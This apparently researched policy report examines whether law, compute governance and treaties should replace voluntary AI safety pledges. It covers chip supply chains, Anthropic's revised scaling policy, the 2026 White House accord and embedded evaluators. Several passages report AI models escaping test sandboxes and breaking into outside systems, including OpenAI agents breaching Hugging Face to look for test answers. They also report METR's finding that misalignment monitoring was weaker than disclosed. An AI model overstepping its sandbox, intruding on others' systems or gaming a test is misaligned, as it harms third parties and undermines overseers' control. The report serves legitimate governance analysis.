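# Binding alternatives to voluntary AI safety pledges: law, compute governance and international agreements

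## Computing power and the makers of frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most safety oversight of them rests on voluntary pledges, which the companies write, interpret and can withdraw, and which no outside body can enforce. There are three main ways to replace or reinforce these pledges. Legislatures can impose legal duties on the companies. Governments can use their control or knowledge of chips, data centres and training runs to steer what companies do, an approach called compute governance. States can also agree with one another on what they will allow on their territory.

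One worry behind all of this is misuse, in which someone uses a model to build cyber-weapons or biological weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a set of proposals modelled on the institutions that govern nuclear energy, traced the first government rules mainly to that fear. Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it. Serious accidents can also happen without anyone intending harm, when a system fails somewhere people depend on it.

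### How a company trains and runs a model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer (the company that trains the model) sets these weights in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, the developer makes the model usable by giving it examples of good answers to imitate and having it attempt tasks repeatedly while the software reinforces whatever led to success. Running the trained model is called inference, and every reply to a user and every step of an AI agent writing code takes more computing. A developer can also train a finished model further, so its abilities may change after release.

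AI developers spend a small part of their research and development computing budget on the final training runs behind their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, compared the two amounts at three companies, counting pre-training and post-training together as the final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion on final runs, just under 10%. The shares were roughly 12% and 23% for Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and unreleased models. The gap in computation actually performed is probably a little smaller than the gap in spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments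 than during a final run.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and development and the other half for inference, or serving its users. A rule that applies only to final training runs therefore covers the step that produces the model but leaves out most of a developer's computing.

### What FLOP and FLOP/s measure

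Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Its basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total work in, for example, a training run, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast hardware does that work.

The usual yardstick for hardware is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists its rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second for short, 8-bit numbers. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum per second without stopping, they would need nearly three days to match one second of an H100's work.

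Rate and total come together in a simple formula:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed actually achieved)

As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Repeating it on 100,000 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, would take a little over three months. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost around $470 million. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones would roughly double both the time and the cost. Developers now publish very little about their training runs, so larger ones may well exist.

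Different chips run at different speeds, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method compares specifications on paper and can mislead. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in operations per second had grown 2.6-fold.

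The choice of unit also matters for rules, because many proposals and several laws use a compute threshold, a quantity of compute above which a rule starts to apply or an activity is prohibited. Such a threshold can be set in either total FLOP or FLOP/s, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells), a study of how states could enforce AI treaties. A limit in FLOP applies to a piece of work, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a stock of hardware, whatever its owner uses it for.

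### The developers and their landlords

Five American developers probably had the most compute in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of that year are below, in millions of H100-equivalents, each with a 90% uncertainty range.

| Developer | Central estimate | Range | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
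| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its parent, SpaceX |

The ranges overlap so much that the order at the top is close to a guess. The list also leaves out China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax train competitive models on far less hardware. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models for cyber capabilities, at a level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

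OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The owners are mostly giant cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. A government that wants to know about a training run can therefore often ask both the developer and the company that owns the hardware.

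Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the capacity in operation. Smaller developers, scientific models and the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements used much of the rest. A large cluster of chips is therefore a reason to ask what it is being used for, but it does not prove that anyone is training a frontier model.

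The largest AI data centers are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second with 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because some chips do much more computing per watt than others. Most of the largest known sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips.

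### Where the chips come from

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia designs the best-known ones and accounted for over 66% of AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design their own. Most of these companies do not manufacture their chips, and the number of firms falls quickly at earlier stages of the supply chain.

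Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes how AI chips are made. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses those machines to make the processors for nearly all the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies it with data quickly and is the most expensive component of the finished chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, for which Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative supplier of comparable scale or yield.

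Two of these inputs go almost entirely into AI. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Counting the output of advanced packaging lines would therefore give a fairly good count of new AI chips.

For supporters of compute governance, the small number of manufacturers in the AI supply chain is the central physical fact. Belfield compares it with the nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and argue that there are so few plants that it is feasible to monitor every new chip, or in the worst case to halt production altogether. They deliberately consider only technical feasibility, and not the harder question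 of whether Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States would agree to such measures.

Huawei lost access to TSMC under American export controls and now gets its Ascend chips through a second supply chain, with separate manufacturers. Ascend chips made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Huawei is far behind for now. Epoch AI puts the capacity of its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at just 7% of that of Colossus 2. But any plan that relies on TSMC and ASML alone already misses part of the chip supply, and China has strong reasons to expand that part.

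### How fast compute is growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate had been roughly sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

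The largest training runs have grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020. This gap cannot last, because the leading developers would eventually need every chip on the market. If two developers that together hold a fifth of the world's compute keep growing a third faster than the total, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, chip production will limit how fast they can grow.

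Training the most advanced models is getting more expensive, and fewer companies can afford it. Belfield therefore expects frontier regulation to concern five to ten of the world's biggest companies, but acknowledges that this argument assumes more compute will keep producing better models. Better algorithms, or ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, would weaken the argument.

Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, so a training run of a given size costs about a third less each year. At that pace, it would cost roughly a seventh as much after five years. Developers behind the frontier may also save on experiments by learning from the leaders, but the evidence is thin. Of the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax fits the idea and Z.ai does not. If a dangerous ability needs a certain amount of compute today,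 more people will be able to afford it later, even while only a few developers can build frontier models.

### Where a rule can bind

Rules on computing power and frontier AI can be set by companies, by national law or by agreements among states. A company can bind itself by publishing a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. A legislature can bind all companies within its jurisdiction, with or without their consent. European Union regulations do the same, since they apply to companies directly. An agreement among states binds governments, which usually have to pass their own laws before anything changes inside a data centre. The levels can also reinforce one another. In Belfield's scheme, an international agency would monitor each country's regulation, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

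Rules at these levels can be compared by whom they bind, what they require, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. A rule might bind a developer, a cloud company, a chip maker or a state. It can require as little as publishing a document or as much as not training a model at all. With a voluntary pledge, the company itself decides who is bound, what is required and who checks, and a breach brings some embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers. A law can bring in an outside auditor or a regulator, with fines or an order to stop, but it is harder to enforce across borders. Checking and enforcement are the difficult parts of agreements between states, because inspectors need permission to enter a country and there is no world police force to back them.

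## Voluntary pledges and how companies have kept them

Some voluntary pledges are safety frameworks, which a company writes for itself. Others are joint promises that companies make to a government, usually at a public event. A legislature can later make either kind a legal duty, as California did when it required developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

| | A company's own safety framework | A joint promise to a government | A promise that a law later makes enforceable |
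|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | One company | The companies that sign | Every company the law covers |
| What it requires | Whatever the company writes | General steps that all the signatories could accept | What the company published, plus any legal minimum |
| Who checks | The company, or reviewers it chooses | Usually outside researchers, from public information | A public authority |
| What follows a breach | Bad publicity, or a rewritten framework | Bad publicity and perhaps an annoyed government | Fines or court orders |

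Even when a law makes frameworks enforceable, companies still write much of the text and can keep their legal promises apart from their voluntary ones. In a post explaining its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) noted that it meets the new legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator may therefore be able to punish a breach of that document but not of Anthropic's better-known voluntary policy.

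### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured the first big joint commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Private sector helps lead the way*, by the law firm Crowell). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments, including promises to attack their own models in search of dangerous faults (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish what their models could and could not safely do. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which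 excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the best models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), went further by agreeing to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below that level. Four more companies signed later. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates frontier models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework but much harder to check whether it has kept the promise not to build a model, because each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has crossed it.

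### What the scorecards measure

The most direct attempt to check the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They scored the public disclosures of all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

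A zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. This ambiguity matters most for security, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. High scores can also mislead, because a company can publish a page about red-teaming without having done it well. Wang and colleagues also had to decide what vaguely worded promises required. Several signatories, such as Adobe and Palantir, did not compete at the frontier, so commitments limited to models beyond the frontier may have required little of them. The average is therefore weak evidence of how often companies broke their promises, and better evidence of how little outsiders could confirm two years later.

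The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. For its December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, from risk assessment to governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and DeepSeek, got grades in the D range. These grades compare companies with the panel's view of good practice, which may differ from what the companies promised, so a company that pledged almost nothing could keep every promise and still get a D.

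### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better case for studying what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep, which neither scorecard can show. The policy contained one of the most demanding promises any developer had made, and the company has published its reasons for changing it.

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy made if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely blank, planning to fill them in once it understood more powerful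 models better.

The company hoped that the policy would push its staff to build safeguards in time and lead competitors to adopt similar rules. It also expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected governments to be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the unconditional promise to pause. The policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its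 ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its accompanying post. The thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove it was high either. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards needed at higher levels were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strongest protection against theft by leading state hackers "currently not possible".

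The policy still contains a weaker promise to delay, in an appendix. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. "Highly capable" means, for now, that a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The promise doesn't apply in a close race with a less careful competitor.

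The company also added several things:

- It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment and other areas. It describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, and not as hard commitments.
- Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which sets out what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.
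- An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their comments.
- About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. This check does not extend to whether the results were safe.

On a critical reading, Anthropic kept the promise while compliance was manageable and withdrew it before compliance could hurt the company. The company's own account gives this reading good support. Anthropic applied the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it says was a reasonable cost, then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have meant stopping. It had already loosened smaller parts of the policy. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level in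 advance, and on 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its level 3 security to keep out sophisticated insiders. The company gave a technical reason for each change, and the reasons may well be sound, but nobody outside Anthropic had to accept them. Under the current policy, the chief executive and one designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps choose the board.

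Critics can also object that Anthropic itself judges whether most of the new conditions apply. It decides whether it has a clear lead and whether a model is highly capable. It also decides whether the redactions in a Risk Report are significant enough to require a review, although the many employees who see the full report can object. Clear evidence of a lead may be rare, because the compute estimates for the leading developers overlap widely.

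In Anthropic's defence, keeping the old promise might have made the world less safe. That would be true only if competitors had continued during a pause, if they were less careful than Anthropic, and if Anthropic's work at the frontier did more good than the pause would have. The first condition is plausible. The other two are harder to judge, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing them. A pause by a leading developer might also have alarmed governments into acting, which is roughly what the company had hoped for in 2023.

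Anthropic's candour is a better point in its favour. It considered keeping the promise in name by defining the blank levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. The Risk Reports also give outsiders more to examine than before. Anthropic
still dropped the promise, however, and its own conclusion favours binding rules. It writes that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

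### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another joint promise. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

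The press uses two names for the document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use for AI. The wire story *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) quotes the text at length and gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". This is very probably the official title, and specialist publications on privacy law and public policy also use it.

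Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
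4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the mention of hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, as Mascellino recounts, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, an internal team alone is not enough, because executives can ignore it. The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord, since it lets safety staff and auditors bypass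 the executives.

But the company still picks the auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the findings. A company that fails to set up the layers faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. He also listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act when people use models for harm, which is different from acting against a developer that skips its audit.

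Fewer companies signed than in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed that year, did not sign this time, and neither did the Chinese developers that had joined in Seoul. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

The people involved disagreed about what the accord meant. Basu reports that Amodei stressed it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with both views. The signatories write that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, and that they will carry them out whether or not they are required to.

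Outside experts were also divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI open.

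### The case for pledges

Companies can adopt pledges quickly. The accord appeared within weeks of some of the incidents that prompted it, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had already made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete, according to Duball. Speed is a real advantage of pledges if a law takes two years to pass and models change every few months.

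The companies also know their models best, and they can correct a rule that works badly. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than well. If a statute had set the interval, the legislature might have had to amend it. The same freedom allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Flexibility is most valuable for test methods and schedules, because nobody yet knows the right answer, and is less clearly an advantage for the decision to stop, because that is where the company has most to lose.

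Supporters also argue that pledges prepare the ground for law. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a national safety system. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that such frameworks helped to inform rules in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic is assessing its own influence, but lawmakers do now require a type of document that AI companies invented.

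At the federal level, pledges have so far taken the place of a law. The 2023 signatories expected their promises to last until regulation arrived. Three years later, Trump pointed to the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to support calls for guardrails. Pledges seem to either speed up legislation or remove the pressure for it, depending on what the legislature and the president already wanted.

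### Evaluators let in by consent

Companies can also let outsiders see things that no current law requires them to show. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

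METR's first major test of the idea came five days later, with its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

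METR depends on Anthropic's permission for access and still published a critical verdict, which is fairly strong evidence that access by consent can produce real criticism. The access also changed METR's conclusions, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The same finding shows the weakness of redactions. The public knows that the hidden examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, but cannot examine them or judge how much worse. The review also does not require Anthropic to do anything. Under the company's policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, with board approval in some cases. METR's reassurance will also stop applying as models improve, because it depends on the limits of what they could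 do in July 2026.

The comparison with bank examiners therefore holds only in part. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR has similar access to Anthropic but lacks these powers. Withdrawing that access would damage Anthropic's reputation, particularly after a critical review, but no law requires the company to host METR.

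OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four groups makes it less likely that one evaluator's blind spot or dependence on the company decides the outcome. A delay could do damage because developers release new models every few months, so a late warning may reach the public after the model is already in wide use.

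## The argument for replacing pledges with binding rules

METR can examine Anthropic's models only while Anthropic allows it, and a company can drop any other pledge in the same way once keeping it becomes expensive. The argument for binding rules starts from this weakness. It has five premises:

1. Part of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people outside the company that built it.
2. Competition punishes a developer that holds back alone.
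3. A pledge binds neither the company's rivals nor its own later management.
4. An enforced rule changes what pays, so that holding back becomes the better choice.
5. A government can write and enforce such a rule well enough.

Someone can accept that pledges fall short and still reject the conclusion, because a bad law could be worse than a weak promise.

### Harm to people outside the company

If a developer bore the harm from every accident it caused, it would have a good reason to prevent accidents. But the harm can fall on others, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use.

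Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in by an autonomous AI system over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible.

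Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company had been testing internally how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and looked for the test answers at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not yet released at least one of the models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

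State and federal officials responded mostly by trying to find out what had happened. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the incident (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 4 August 2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley opened another, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information for judging the safety of its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had already investigated at length and published a detailed report.

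The incident shows that outsiders can suffer some of the damage, but not that the damage will be enormous. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The much larger harms that worry supporters of regulation are still predictions.

Some critics accept this premise but would rather make companies pay for the damage they cause. In principle, this solves the problem completely, because a developer that has to cover other people's losses will treat them as its own, and no regulator has to guess which precautions are worth taking. A first test is under way in California, where Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI over the break-in. They argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company.

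The outcome of such cases is hard to predict. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins said that hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke into a site, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face. In its share offering prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply.

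Liability would have gaps even if the law were clear. Victims need to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it when OpenAI came forward. A court also cannot collect more than a company has, so the threat of damages gives a developer no extra reason for caution as the possible harm grows beyond what it could pay. This limit hardly matters for a break-in the size of the one at Hugging Face, but it matters a great deal for a catastrophe.

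Insurance could help with accidents of moderate size, since insurers have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. But insurers cap their payouts and set prices largely from past losses, and frontier AI has had few. Liability is itself a form of binding rule, since it is a legal duty that courts enforce. It would probably work best alongside a duty to report incidents, so that victims could find out who had harmed them.

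### Why a developer won't hold back alone

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each can either hold back for safety or race ahead. The numbers in this illustration are invented and represent how well each developer does overall, counting profit, influence and safety together.

| Illustration | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
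| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A publicly promises to hold back, the payoffs stay the same.

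Many people inside the companies describe their position similarly. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They expect AI development to accelerate once AI systems can do AI research, and wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing frontier development, but did not call for a slowdown now.

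The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Both companies endorsed the letter. In an early count, signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They include many people who help decide how fast their companies move and who have experienced the competitive pressure first-hand.

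Company leaders have said similar things under their own names. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026) and told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release.

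Calls for common limits are easy to make. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would race while making them, but so would a company that wanted good publicity, or rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Companies' positions on actual bills are better evidence. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, a demanding California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They now want California to strengthen SB 53, the milder law that followed it. OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside them, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. That requirement would place some burden on OpenAI, though perhaps not very much, because the company has since let in four groups of evaluators by choice.

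There is also some evidence against the premise. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training, and the company did so without waiting for its rivals. A company may well gain more than it loses from a short pause to fix a serious security fault. The premise is more convincing for long or expensive restraint, such as the pause Anthropic no longer promises to make alone.

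Defenders of self-regulation can reply that reputation already acts as a penalty. If customers, employees and investors punish a reckless developer so severely that it loses more than 1 point by racing in the illustration, it will hold back without any law. Public pressure did have an effect in July. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described calls from within the industry for fuller disclosure, and OpenAI later allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. But reputation depends on what the public finds out. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a May incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

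Developers also compete repeatedly, which can make restraint rational. Suppose B responds to any racing by racing in every later round. If A races, it gets 4 points instead of 3 now, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Holding back is better for A if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing and later rounds matter. If the first company to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close, the threat of retaliation won't deter racing. The dispute over this premise therefore depends partly on how decisive a lead would be, which nobody yet knows.

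### What a pledge leaves open

The third premise is true almost by definition, and companies other than Anthropic have shown it. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if certain dangers came close.

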